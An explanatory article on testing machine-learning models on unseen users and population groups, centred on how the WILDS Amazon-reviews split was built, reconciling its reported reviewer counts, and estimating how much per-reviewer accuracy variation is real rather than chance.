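# Testing generalisation across users and population groups in distribution-shift benchmarks

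## What is a test split by user or group?

Machine learning researchers divide a dataset into a training set, from which a model learns, and a test set of separate examples, on which they score it. This division is called a split. In a split by user, all the text from any one person goes into the same set, so every test example comes from someone whose text is not in the training set. In a test by group, researchers sort the test examples into groups, such as comments that mention a particular religion, and score the model on each group separately. Both tests help to estimate how well a system will work for people who were absent from its training data or rare in it. Any difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift.

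WILDS is a commonly cited benchmark (a shared set of datasets and scoring rules) that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues described in *WILDS* (2020) and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. Two of its ten datasets contain text written by the public: Amazon product reviews and comments on online articles.

### What a random split leaves untested

The usual method is a random split. A 2021 blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the simplest version, which randomly assigns half of the collected data points to the training set and half to the test set. The assignment doesn't depend on who wrote each review, so one person's reviews can end up in both sets, and usually do. Suppose each review has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If a customer wrote five reviews and one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is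 in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.84%. For a customer with only two reviews, the chance is still 80%.

The overlap is just as large in some real datasets. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 20 classifiers, each with its own random split, that sort transcripts into classes such as Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder. Across the 20 test sets, 89.2% of the human transcripts came from a speaker who also appeared in the training set. The overall accuracy of 0.886 therefore mostly reflects accuracy on familiar speakers. Measuring accuracy on new speakers would require a split by speaker.

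Splitting by user matters when a person's habits help to predict the answer. In the Amazon reviews that Koh and colleagues print as examples, one customer gives five stars to a pair of shoes while complaining that the colour fades quickly, and another gives four stars to a product that works well but tilts forward a little. A model that has seen the first customer's earlier reviews may have learned how generous that customer is, which improves its score on a random split but doesn't help it with new customers. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping each user on one side of the split, noting that a user's posts share writing style, vocabulary and risk status. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) notes that researchers do not apply this practice consistently.

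In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn the habits of particular writers. They trained BERT, a language model then close to the state of the art, on three datasets of language-understanding questions written by paid crowdworkers. BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. For the most productive writer in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it reached an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The researchers then held out all the questions by five occasional writers, trained on everyone else's, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They did this for five different sets of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell every time, by 12 to 23 percentage points. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the cases.

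A random split does not always give a higher score than a split by user or group, and the difference varies a good deal with the task. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), two classifiers of leukaemia images scored 0.039 higher in AUROC under a random split of images than under a split by patient. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) found no such difference on Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words, where accuracy was 0.931 on unseen speakers and 0.925 under a random split. A plausible explanation is that a spoken word's label does not depend on who says it, unlike a star rating, which can mean different things from different reviewers.

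A user split on its own has a weakness too, because it mixes two sources of error. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, separated them. (In federated learning, many devices train one shared model through a coordinating server, and most devices may never take part.) Their method first sets aside some users entirely, for example 20%, and then sets aside some of the data of each remaining user. This gives three error rates and two gaps:

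- The out-of-sample gap is the error on new data from known users minus the error on the training data.
- The participation gap is the error on unseen users minus the error on new data from known users.

Suppose a model's error is 10% on its training reviews, 18% on new reviews by the same people and 21% on reviews by strangers. The 8-point difference between the first two is the out-of-sample gap, and the 3-point difference between the last two is the participation gap. A random split would measure only the out-of-sample gap, and a user split that didn't test new reviews by the same people would show a single gap of 11 points. Yuan and colleagues found a participation gap in all six of their tasks, four with images and two with text. They also showed that the gap must be zero if every user's data follow the same distribution, which makes it a rough measure of how much users differ. Four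 years later, *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) observed that most theoretical work in the field still concentrated on the out-of-sample gap.

A user split also does not cover everything else that changes when a system goes into use. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared the error estimated from several kinds of split with the error on freshly collected samples for seven language tasks. Random splits consistently underestimated the error on the new samples, and splits designed to be harder sometimes did too. For this reason, the Reddit study added a second test, training on users whose first observed post came before 2022 and testing on users who appeared later. The choice of split determines which form of generalisation a test measures, as *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, points out.

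### Domains, weights and kinds of shift

Koh and colleagues describe these situations with one piece of notation. A domain is a labelled source of data within a dataset, such as one reviewer, one hospital or one demographic group. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, which covers the inputs, the correct answers and how the two go together. The training data and the test data are both mixtures of these distributions:

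$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$, and the weights in each mixture add up to 1. A domain with a training weight of zero is absent from the training data. In this notation, only the weights change between training and test, so a given reviewer writes and rates in the same way in both. This is a simplification, since people's habits change.

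In a **subpopulation shift**, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. Take a model that is 92% accurate on one group and 60% accurate on another. If the first group supplies 90% of the test data, the model's average accuracy is

0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 60% = 88.8%.

If the two groups supply equal shares of the test data, average accuracy is 76%, even though the model's accuracy on each group is unchanged. A company that measured 88.8% on its existing customers and then expanded into a market with equal shares of the two groups would see accuracy fall by 12.8 points with the same model. If all the test data came from the second group, accuracy would be 60%, the lowest that any mixture of the two groups can produce.

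In **domain generalisation**, the training and test domains do not overlap. For example, one WILDS dataset uses tissue images from some hospitals for training and from a different hospital for testing. The arithmetic above cannot be used in advance here, because nobody knows the model's accuracy on the new hospital until someone has labelled data from it. Success depends on the new domain resembling the training domains in ways relevant to the task.

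Some problems are a **hybrid** of domain generalisation and subpopulation shift. Another WILDS dataset has satellite images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onwards for testing. The test years are new, so this is domain generalisation. It is also subpopulation shift, because both sets cover the same regions, some regions have far fewer images than others, and the benchmark scores a model on its worst region.

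Koh and colleagues also class their split of Amazon reviews by user as a hybrid of domain generalisation and subpopulation shift. Every test reviewer has a training weight of zero, so the split by itself is domain generalisation under the definition above. The researchers add a subpopulation element because they want a model that works consistently across reviewers as well as on average. They treat each reviewer as a small subpopulation and look at those for whom the model does badly. If they reported only the average, the same split would be a pure domain generalisation test.

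The training and test reviewers also come from one pool, split at random. Yuan and colleagues point out that this makes the problem easier than many other shifts, because the training data resemble the whole population more closely as they include more users. A random split by user therefore tests a model on new people from the same population, rather than on a different population.

### Three meanings of "group"

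In the Amazon data, each group is an individual author. Splitting by author requires only an account identifier, which most platforms already have, and may produce thousands of groups with a few dozen texts each.

A group can also be **a set of users who share a trait**. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and information about the users who wrote them, such as gender, country and reputation. No user appears in more than one part of the split, but different users from the same country can appear in different parts. The split therefore tests domain generalisation if each user is treated as a domain, and can test subpopulation shift if each country is.

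In CivilComments, the WILDS dataset for detecting toxic comments, a group is **a set of comments that mention a particular identity**. There are eight identities, including female, Muslim and Black. According to the WILDS website, the dataset concerns comments that mention these identities, not comments by people who hold them. For example, one comment asks what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, so it counts towards both of those groups.

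Good results under one meaning do not guarantee good results under another. A filter might treat every mention of Black people fairly and still misclassify comments by Black authors. Koh and colleagues cite several studies in which language tools did worse on African-American Vernacular English than on Standard American English. Any test based on mentions could miss this problem.

### Training and scoring

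Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error over all training examples. Every example counts equally, so a group that supplies 2% of the examples has 2% of the weight in that average. A model can therefore do badly on that group and still have a low average error. Average accuracy, the share of all test examples that the model gets right, can likewise be high even when the model does badly on a small group.

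**Worst-group accuracy** is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. In the example with two groups it is 60%, whatever the mixture. On the WILDS comments, a model from standard training averaged 92.2% in the 2021 results, and its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. (The model was DistilBERT, a small language model of that period, and the groups also separated toxic from non-toxic comments.)

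Worst-group accuracy suits a handful of groups with many test examples each. It works poorly for thousands of individual users, because the lowest score may belong to one person who is very unusual or whose score is low by chance. On the Amazon reviews, accuracy for single reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Koh and colleagues therefore use **10th-percentile accuracy** there, which they took from federated learning. It is the score a tenth of the way up when users are ranked from lowest to highest accuracy. With 1,000 users, that is roughly the 100th lowest score, and about 90% of users reach or exceed it. Each user counts equally, however many reviews they write. The measure does not show how low accuracy falls below that point, so two models can have the same 10th-percentile accuracy even if one gets half the reviews right for the users below it and the other gets almost none.

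These scores let us measure the two halves of the Amazon hybrid separately. After standard training, DistilBERT averaged 74.7% on new reviews by reviewers it had trained on and 71.9% on reviewers it had never seen. The 10th-percentile figures were 57.3% and 53.8%, respectively. Scores were thus about 3 points lower for unseen reviewers. The gap between the average and the 10th percentile was much larger, at 17 to 18 points, and was present even for familiar reviewers.

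### The purpose of WILDS

When Koh and colleagues began their work, most widely used datasets drew their training and test data from the same distribution. Many of the benchmarks with a shift created it artificially, for instance by changing the colours of handwritten digits. The team argued that a model can withstand artificial shifts and still fail under the shifts that arise in practice. They worked with specialists in each field to find datasets with natural shifts, and applied three criteria.

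The first requirement was a **performance drop**, meaning that standard models had to do substantially worse out-of-distribution (on the shifted data) than in-distribution (on data like the training data). This makes sense for a benchmark meant to compare remedies, but it means that WILDS is not a representative sample of distribution shifts. The team also considered splitting Yelp reviews by user, but left that split out, along with other candidates, because the shifts did little harm. The Amazon result therefore doesn't show how often models do worse on new users.

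The second was **real-world relevance**, meaning that the split and the score had to match a situation a deployed system would face. New customers keep signing up to Amazon, so testing on reviewers the model has never seen is realistic. With toxic comments, the practical difficulty is that some identities are present but rare in the training data, so the team chose subpopulation shift for that dataset.

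The third, which the team calls "potential leverage", was training data from which a model could learn to handle the shift. No method can prepare a model for an arbitrary change, so each WILDS dataset has training data from several domains, with each example labelled by domain. Given reviews by more than a thousand people, each labelled by author, a training method could in principle separate what holds for reviewers in general from one person's quirks, which would be impossible with reviews from only one person.

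## How are review datasets split by user?

The product reviews in WILDS come from a much larger collection that Jianmo Ni, Jiacheng Li and Julian McAuley published in 2019 for research on recommendation systems. That collection had no set task or division into training and test data, so Koh and colleagues added both and called the result Amazon-wilds. The task is to predict a review's star rating, from 1 to 5, from its text. To make the split, they applied a series of filters that determined whose reviews could be included, then drew reviewers at random.

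### Filtering the reviews

The team first deleted reviews longer than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the longest input their models could read. They also deleted reviews without text, as well as duplicates, meaning entries with the same star rating, reviewer, product and time. Several of the collection's 2014 and 2018 files contain duplicates, according to LensKit's *Amazon Data*, a guide for recommendation-system researchers. If duplicates had stayed in, the same review could have appeared in both the training set and a test set of reviewers seen in training, but not in a test set of unseen reviewers, because both copies belong to the same person.

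The next step was to take the **30-core** of the remaining data, which is the largest set of reviewers and products in which every reviewer and every product has at least 30 reviews. Finding it takes several rounds, because one deletion can cause another. Suppose a reviewer has 31 reviews, two of them about products with only a dozen reviews each. Removing those two products leaves the reviewer with 29 reviews, so the reviewer is removed too. Each of the other 29 products then loses a review, and any that had exactly 30 is also removed. The process ends when a round removes nothing.

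Koh and colleagues used the 30-core, which keeps only reviewers and products with at least 30 reviews each, because this was standard practice with the collection. The minimum for reviewers makes little difference to the final dataset, since a later step raises it to 150, but the minimum for products matters more because it excludes reviews of products with few reviews, whoever wrote them.

Three further deletions prepared the data for a split by reviewer:

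- **Reviews containing HTML**, the code used to format web pages. The paper gives no reason, but such code is probably not part of how a person writes.
- **Text that one person used in several reviews.** Suppose someone pasted the same sentence into 40 of their 75 test reviews. Their score would then rest on only 36 different texts, and a single mistake by the model could count 40 times.
- **Text that several people used.** The aim was to remove generic reviews. The deletion also ensures that no test review is a word-for-word copy of another person's training review.

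Finally, the team kept only reviewers who still had at least 150 reviews. This leaves 75 reviews for scoring each person and at least 75 more for training if that person is in the training set. Reviewers outside the training set need only the 75 for scoring, but the same minimum applies to them. If their minimum were lower, a drop in accuracy might reflect a difference between heavy and light reviewers rather than the effect of testing on new people.

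### Drawing the reviewers

The team then drew reviewers from this pool with equal probability, regardless of how many reviews each had written, until the training set had about 250,000 reviews and each set of unseen reviewers had at least 100,000. Each set of unseen reviewers has 1,334 people because, at 75 reviews per person, 1,333 would have supplied only 99,975 reviews.

For every training reviewer, they set aside 75 randomly chosen reviews for evaluation and used all the others for training. For every unseen reviewer, they took a random 75. This produced five sets, listed here with the names that the WILDS software gives them:

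| Set | Name in the software | Reviews | Reviewers | Reviewers also in the training set? |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Training | train | 245,502 | 1,252 | – |
| Out-of-distribution validation | val | 100,050 | 1,334 | No |
| Out-of-distribution test | test | 100,050 | 1,334 | No |
| In-distribution validation | id_val | 46,950 | 626 | Yes |
| In-distribution test | id_test | 46,950 | 626 | Yes |

Researchers use a validation set to choose settings, such as how fast a model learns, and keep the test set for the final score. The out-of-distribution validation and test sets share no reviewers, so researchers cannot tune a model to the people in the final test. The in-distribution sets contain new reviews by people whose other reviews are in the training data. Comparing a model's scores on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets estimates the participation gap that Yuan and colleagues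 defined.

Every reviewer in an evaluation set has exactly 75 reviews, so each review accounts for 1.33 percentage points of that person's accuracy. Reviewers in the training set have at least 75 reviews and an average of 196, and one reviewer in the first release of the dataset had 3,198. Standard training gives that person about 43 times the weight of someone with 75 reviews.

The split separates reviewers but not products or dates. A test reviewer may write about a kettle that several training reviewers also bought, or may have written years before them. A company using such a model would usually encounter new reviewers, new products and later dates together. Koh and colleagues tested dates and product categories in separate experiments on the same source. Performance fell only modestly on later dates, and the effect of new categories varied by category.

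*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) later added 3,462,668 reviews with the star ratings removed, for training methods that can learn from unlabelled text. Of these, 268,761 are by the 1,334 test reviewers, an average of about 201 each, and none is among the 75 reviews per reviewer used for scoring. A model trained on the added reviews has been exposed to each test reviewer's writing, though not their ratings, so its score does not measure performance on completely unseen users. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is somewhat artificial, because a real Amazon review always comes with a star rating.

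### How many reviewers are there?

The WILDS paper gives inconsistent numbers, though simple arithmetic resolves most of the conflicts. The main text puts 5,008 users in the training set, the appendix puts 1,252 there, and an overview figure gives 2,586 for the whole dataset. The appendix also gives the size of an in-distribution set as both 626 and 662.

The training set has 1,252 reviewers. Sagawa and colleagues, who used the same labelled data, give the same number. If each reviewer has 75 reviews set aside, the total is 93,900, which equals the combined size of the two in-distribution sets and implies that each training reviewer is in only one of them. The five sets add up to 539,502 reviews, the total that Koh and colleagues report.

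The figure of 5,008 training reviewers comes from the first release, which had a training set of 1,000,124 reviews. It was probably wrong even then. The first version of the paper gives a total of 7,642 reviewers, and subtracting the two sets of 1,334 unseen reviewers leaves 4,974. It also gives an average of 201 training reviews per person, which fits 4,974 people but not 5,008.

Sagawa and colleagues report that the whole dataset has 3,920 reviewers. The figure of 2,586 is the sum of 1,252 and 1,334, so it leaves out one of the two sets of unseen reviewers.

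**Each in-distribution set has 626 reviewers.** One table lists 662, evidently because two digits were swapped. At 75 reviews each, 626 reviewers supply 46,950 reviews, which matches the reported size, whereas 662 would supply 49,650. The same table also swaps the sizes of the out-of-distribution test set and the in-distribution validation set.

The training set probably shrank with version 1.1 of the benchmark. The WILDS team announced that they had changed some datasets and default models in that version so that most would train in under ten hours. The announcement doesn't mention the Amazon data, but the dates and sizes fit. The default model for these reviews also changed, from BERT to the smaller DistilBERT. Results from the first release therefore come from about four times as many training reviews and a larger model, and shouldn't be compared directly with later results.

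### Who remains after the filters?

Everyone with a labelled review in Amazon-wilds wrote at least 150 reviews that passed the filters, far more than most Amazon reviewers have written. After the same filtering, Sagawa and colleagues found only 25,614 reviewers with at least 75 reviews.

Their counts also make it possible to estimate how prolific the benchmark's reviewers are. Adding together the reviews used for training, scoring and unlabelled data gives these averages:

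- Training reviewers: 271 reviews each
- Out-of-distribution validation reviewers: 274
- Out-of-distribution test reviewers: 276
- Extra reviewers, whose reviews are available only without star ratings: 135

The first three averages are close, as expected after a random draw. The extra reviewers wrote about half as much because their minimum was 75 reviews rather than 150. They therefore cannot have the same distribution as the other reviewers, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the distributions as identical in every set. Anyone who uses the extra reviewers' text to prepare a model for the test reviewers is using text from a somewhat different population.

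This makes the split a less realistic test on new customers, who often have only one or a few reviews. The test reviewers are new to the model but experienced, and each one's 75 test reviews are a random sample of their reviews that passed the filters. The benchmark doesn't measure whether a model does better or worse on occasional reviewers. Their ratings might be easier to predict if they write only when they are delighted or furious, or harder to predict if they write very little.

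The other filters also affect who is included, though less obviously. Someone who wrote 400 reviews but used the same few phrases in most of them may be left with fewer than 150 and be excluded. So may someone who writes very long reviews or mostly buys unusual products. Removing repeated text makes each person's score more reliable, but it also excludes a style of reviewing that a deployed system would certainly encounter.

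Scoring people individually requires some of this selection. A person with one test review can only have an accuracy of 0% or 100%, so 10th-percentile accuracy would be meaningless for such people. Average accuracy doesn't require several reviews per person. A test set of 100,000 people with one review each would measure average accuracy on occasional reviewers at least as precisely as the present set measures it on prolific ones. Adding such a set would show whether the results carry over to occasional reviewers, but not how much accuracy varies from person to person.

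Each entry has the review text, a star rating, a reviewer identifier, a product identifier, a product category, a time and a short summary, but nothing on the remaining reviewers' age, gender, country or first language. If a model does badly on a tenth of the reviewers, researchers can read their reviews and look at what they bought, but cannot check whether these people are, for example, mostly older or mostly writing in a second language. The reviewer identifier also belongs to an account, which several members of a household may share.

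### Yelp and LEAF

The Yelp user split, which Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS, uses reviews from the Yelp Open Dataset. Its training set has 1,000,104 reviews by 11,856 people, an average of 84 each and a minimum of 25. There are two out-of-distribution evaluation sets, made up of reviews by people absent from the training set, and two in-distribution sets with reviews by people who also appear in training. Each of these four sets has 40,000 reviews by 1,600 people, with exactly 25 reviews per person, a third of the number in the Amazon data.

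The lower minimum lets in less prolific reviewers, but it makes each person's score coarser. Each review now changes a person's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so it can be 52%, 56% or 60% but nothing in between. This may be why the 10th-percentile accuracy was 56.0% in all four evaluation sets, for familiar and unseen reviewers alike. A difference of 3.5 points, like the one between the two groups in the Amazon data, could easily go unnoticed.

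Accuracy varied only a little more between Yelp reviewers than chance would produce. The Yelp and Amazon splits also differ in the number of reviews per person and in what people review, so this doesn't show that Yelp users are more alike than Amazon users. The first release of the Amazon data is a better match for Yelp than the final one, because its training set was about the same size as Yelp's and the team used the same BERT model on both. The final Amazon training set is only a quarter as large.

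LEAF, a benchmark for federated learning that Caldas and colleagues published in 2018, includes tweets grouped by account and lines from Shakespeare's plays grouped by character. Koh and colleagues cite it, among other works, for the practice of scoring users at percentiles. LEAF's software lets researchers hold out either whole users or some of each user's data, and only the first option tests a model on new users. A LEAF score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report which option they used. Most accounts in the Twitter data have only a few tweets, which makes them more like ordinary users than the Amazon reviewers are, but also leaves too little text to score most of them individually.

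### The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus

*The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) presents a collection of reviews written between 2015 and 2019 in English, Japanese, German, French, Spanish and Chinese. Each language has 200,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for development (also called validation) and 5,000 for testing. Each review has an anonymised reviewer identifier, but the description of the three sets does not include a rule that keeps each reviewer in only one of them. A score on this corpus should therefore not be read as a score on new reviewers. Anyone with the data can compare the identifiers in the training and test sets, and make a new split if they overlap.

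Even with no overlap, the corpus would be poorly suited to measuring differences between people. At 75 reviews per person, a test set of 5,000 reviews has room for only 66 reviewers. Keung and colleagues also balanced the ratings, so that each number of stars accounts for 20% of the reviews in every language. This stops a model from scoring well by always predicting the most common rating, but it also removes some of the differences between reviewers. If someone gives five stars to nearly everything, balancing will tend to discard many of their five-star reviews and keep a larger share of their other reviews, so they will look less generous than they are. Koh and colleagues describe no such balancing in Amazon-wilds.

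Keung and colleagues used the corpus to train a model on reviews in some languages and test it on others, which is a shift between groups of reviewers rather than between individuals. They also proposed scoring models by mean absolute error, the average number of stars by which a prediction is wrong. If the correct rating is five stars, a prediction of four is an error of 1 and a prediction of one is an error of 4, whereas accuracy, the measure used in WILDS, treats both as equally wrong. This matters for a user split because a model may often be wrong by one star on a reviewer who is slightly more generous than average. Accuracy would make the model look much worse on that reviewer than mean absolute error would.

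### Can researchers still get the data?

Amazon-wilds is available through the WILDS software (version 2.0.1 on the Python Package Index). The download is about 7 gigabytes and is divided into the five sets, so everyone who uses the same version tests on the same people. The software's ten datasets do not include the Yelp split, so researchers have to rebuild it from Yelp's own files. Unless they have the original list of users, a new random draw will select different people.

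Permission to use the Amazon reviews is less clear. The WILDS website lists the dataset's licence as "None" and says the original authors ask people to use the data only for research. This request isn't a licence, so a company shouldn't assume it may build a product with the reviews. The toxic comments in WILDS are in the public domain.

Amazon Reviews 2023, from McAuley Lab, is the successor to the source collection. It has 571.54 million reviews dating from May 1996 to September 2023, and LensKit recommends it for new projects. It records the time of each review to the second or finer, so researchers could combine a user split with a split by date, training on people who reviewed before a certain day and testing on people whose first review came later. They would need to take care when testing an existing model this way, because the new collection covers the same years as the old one and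 may include people on whom the model has already trained.

The dataset-sharing site Hugging Face lists one large collection of US Amazon reviews under "defunct-datasets". In *'all' subset*, a discussion on the collection's page, surya-narayanan (2023) asked for a version already split into training, validation and test sets.

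## How much do scores differ between users, and how much is chance?

In the 2021 tests by Koh and colleagues, DistilBERT's accuracy on unseen Amazon reviewers averaged 71.9%. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%, with a 10th percentile of 53.8%. This variation comes partly from real differences between reviewers and partly from chance.

### New users and difficult users

Koh and colleagues scored models on the validation sets as well as the test sets, and the validation scores help to show how precisely the benchmark measures the drop in performance on new users.

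| Reviewers | Set | Number of reviewers | Average accuracy | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | Validation | 626 | 75.7% | 58.7% |
| Familiar | Test | 626 | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| Unseen | Validation | 1,334 | 72.7% | 55.2% |
| Unseen | Test | 1,334 | 71.9% | 53.8% |

On the test sets, the model's average accuracy is 2.8 points lower for new reviewers than for reviewers in the training data. Training on every reviewer would leave most of the spread between reviewers, since even among those already in the training data, the 10th percentile of reviewer accuracy is 17.4 points below the average.

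The familiar and unseen reviewers are different people, so some of the 2.8-point gap could be due to chance. The two sets of familiar reviewers came from the same pool at random, yet their averages differ by 1 point. Given how widely reviewers vary, a 95% confidence interval for the drop in score on new users runs from about 1.5 to 4 points, so the drop is real but its size is not known very precisely.

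In their summary of performance drops, Koh and colleagues list a gap of 18.1 points for the Amazon data. This is the difference between the average and the 10th percentile for the same unseen reviewers, so it doesn't measure the effect of testing on new people. Part of the gap would appear by chance even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer.

### What would chance alone produce?

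Suppose the model had a true accuracy of 71.9% on every reviewer, where true accuracy means the share of ratings it would get right over an unlimited number of that person's reviews. With only 75 reviews each, the reviewers' scores would still differ, just as 75 tosses of the same coin don't always give the same number of heads. The standard deviation of the scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.719 \times 0.281}{75}} \approx 0.052,$$

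or 5.2 percentage points. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a tenth of the values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average. The 10th percentile would therefore be about 71.9 − 1.28 × 5.2 = 65.2%. Koh and colleagues give 65.4%, based on the binomial distribution, which describes the number of correct answers directly.

Chance alone would put the 10th percentile about 6.5 points below the average and spread the 1,334 scores from roughly 54% to 88%. A reviewer with a score of 12%, or 9 correct predictions out of 75, is far outside that range, so the model is clearly less accurate for some reviewers than for others.

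The Yelp user split gives a different result. BERT averaged 71.5% on unseen Yelp reviewers, almost the same as DistilBERT on Amazon. But each Yelp reviewer has only 25 test reviews, which raises the standard deviation due to chance to 9.0 points. The observed 10th percentile was 56.0%, compared with the 60.1% expected if every reviewer had the same true accuracy.

On Yelp, the model's accuracy averaged 70.9% on reviewers seen in training, slightly lower than on unseen reviewers. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) also notes that accuracy does not drop for unseen reviewers, and it uses a different Yelp split with 100 test reviews for each of them. With 100 reviews, the standard deviation of a reviewer's score due to chance is only 4.5 points.

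### Estimating the real spread

The gap between the 10th percentile expected by chance and the observed one, 11.6 points for Amazon and 4.1 for Yelp, understates how much true accuracy varies between users. This is because independent sources of variation combine by adding their variances (the squares of their standard deviations), not the standard deviations themselves.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) sets out the correction for comparisons between groups. The expected variance of the observed scores is the variance of true accuracy plus the average sampling variance, so subtracting the sampling variance gives an estimate of how much true accuracy varies. The idea goes back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954, and researchers who combine the results of medical or psychological studies have long used it.

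Koh and colleagues don't report the variance of the reviewers' scores, so the calculation has to work backwards from the 10th percentile. The estimates below are the present author's normal approximation, not results from the WILDS paper. On Amazon, the 10th percentile is 18.1 points below the average, which implies a standard deviation of 18.1 ÷ 1.28 = 14.1 points. Removing the part due to chance gives

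$$\sqrt{14.1^2 - 5.2^2} \approx 13.1 \text{ points}.$$

| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test reviews per reviewer | 75 | 25 |
| Average accuracy | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| 10th percentile, observed | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| 10th percentile, if all reviewers had equal true accuracy | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| Standard deviation of scores (estimate) | 14.1 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard deviation due to chance | 5.2 points | 9.0 points |
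| Standard deviation of true accuracy (estimate) | 13 points | 8 points |
| Share of variance due to chance (estimate) | 14% | 56% |
| 10th percentile of true accuracy (estimate) | 55% | 61% |

On Amazon, most of the variation in accuracy between reviewers is real. With unlimited reviews per person, the 10th percentile would rise only from 53.8% to about 55%. On Yelp, more than half of the variation is chance, but the 10th percentile of true accuracy is still about 10 points below the average.

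The raw scores also make the two datasets look more alike than they are, with 10th percentiles only 2.2 points apart. If Yelp reviewers had 75 test reviews each and the same spread in true accuracy, their 10th percentile would be about 59%, more than 5 points above Amazon's. The model and the amount of training data also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate a difference between the two groups of customers.

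With Amazon's average and spread, the normal approximation would put about 2% of reviewers above 100% accuracy, which is impossible, and would make a score as low as 12% very unlikely. The real distribution has a longer tail of low scores, so the estimate of 13 points could be slightly too high.

The other weakness is rounding. A Yelp score of 56% could represent any value between 54% and 58% on a continuous scale, so the standard deviation of true accuracy could be about 5 to 10 points. Allowing for the same rounding on Amazon gives 12.5 to 14 points, so Amazon still has the larger spread.

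A newer text model changed the Amazon result very little. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, applied standard training to nomic-embed-text-v1.5, which accepts longer inputs than BERT. Its accuracy averaged 72.2% across the unseen reviewers and was 55.1% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. By the same approximation, true accuracy still has a standard deviation of about 12 points across reviewers.

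The 13 points on Amazon and the 8 on Yelp do not show why scores differ between reviewers. Some reviewers may write text that gives little clue to their rating, which would make their reviews difficult for any model.

### One review can change a ranking

An Amazon reviewer's score moves in steps of 1.33 points, so the possible scores near the 10th percentile are 52.0% (39 correct), 53.3% (40), 54.7% (41) and 56.0% (42). The 53.8% figure falls between two of these because it is an average over several training runs.

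Koh and colleagues report such averages for standard training and three alternatives. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, while CORAL and IRM penalise certain differences between domains. If each method had three runs, only a few combinations of possible scores can produce the published averages and standard deviations, and the simplest are these:

| Training method | Published 10th percentile (standard deviation) | Scores of three runs that would produce it |
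|---|---:|---|
| Standard training | 53.8% (0.8) | 53.3%, 53.3%, 54.7% |
| Group DRO | 53.3% (0.0) | 53.3%, 53.3%, 53.3% |
| CORAL | 52.9% (0.8) | 52.0%, 53.3%, 53.3% |
| IRM | 52.4% (0.8) | 52.0%, 52.0%, 53.3% |

Each method in this list differs from the next by one step in one run, so the order of the four is weak evidence about which method works best for the worst-off reviewers.

The number of extra correct predictions needed to raise the result by one step also varies widely. The 10th percentile among 1,334 reviewers is roughly the 134th lowest score, and about 22 reviewers probably share each possible score in that region. If the reviewers ranked 115th to 136th all have 40 correct predictions and three of them gain one more each, the 134th score becomes 41 and the benchmark result rises by 1.33 points. If the reviewers with 40 correct predictions are instead ranked 133rd to 154th, 21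 of them must improve before the result changes.

The standard deviations in the table measure only variation between training runs, not the effect of which reviewers happened to be in the test set. Under the normal approximation, this sampling of reviewers adds a standard error of about 0.7 points to the 10th percentile, so a 95% interval extends roughly one step in each direction. Much of this error cancels out when comparing two methods on the same reviewers, but it matters for any claim about Amazon reviewers in general.

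The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) presents LISA, which had the best 10th-percentile accuracy of the methods compared on Amazon but a lower average than standard training. Zhu and colleagues quote leaderboard figures of 54.7% at the 10th percentile and 70.7% on average for LISA, against 54.2% and 72.0% for standard training. LISA's lead at the 10th percentile is again about what a one-step difference in one of three runs would produce. Its lower average means about 1,300 more wrong predictions among the 100,050 test reviews.

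A company could still reasonably prefer a method that gives up some average accuracy to help the worst-served users. But the company would need better evidence that those users benefit, such as the change in accuracy for each reviewer in the bottom tenth, measured on more reviews.

### Why the minimum falls as groups are added

Worst-group accuracy depends even more on chance than 10th-percentile accuracy when there are many small groups. If a model's true accuracy is 71.9% for every reviewer and each has 75 reviews, the lowest score will be about 64% on average among 10 reviewers, 58% among 100 and 54% among 1,334. The lowest score falls only because a larger set of reviewers is more likely to include one with an unusually low score by chance. The 10th percentile settles near 65% once there are enough reviewers, and the average stays at 71.9%.

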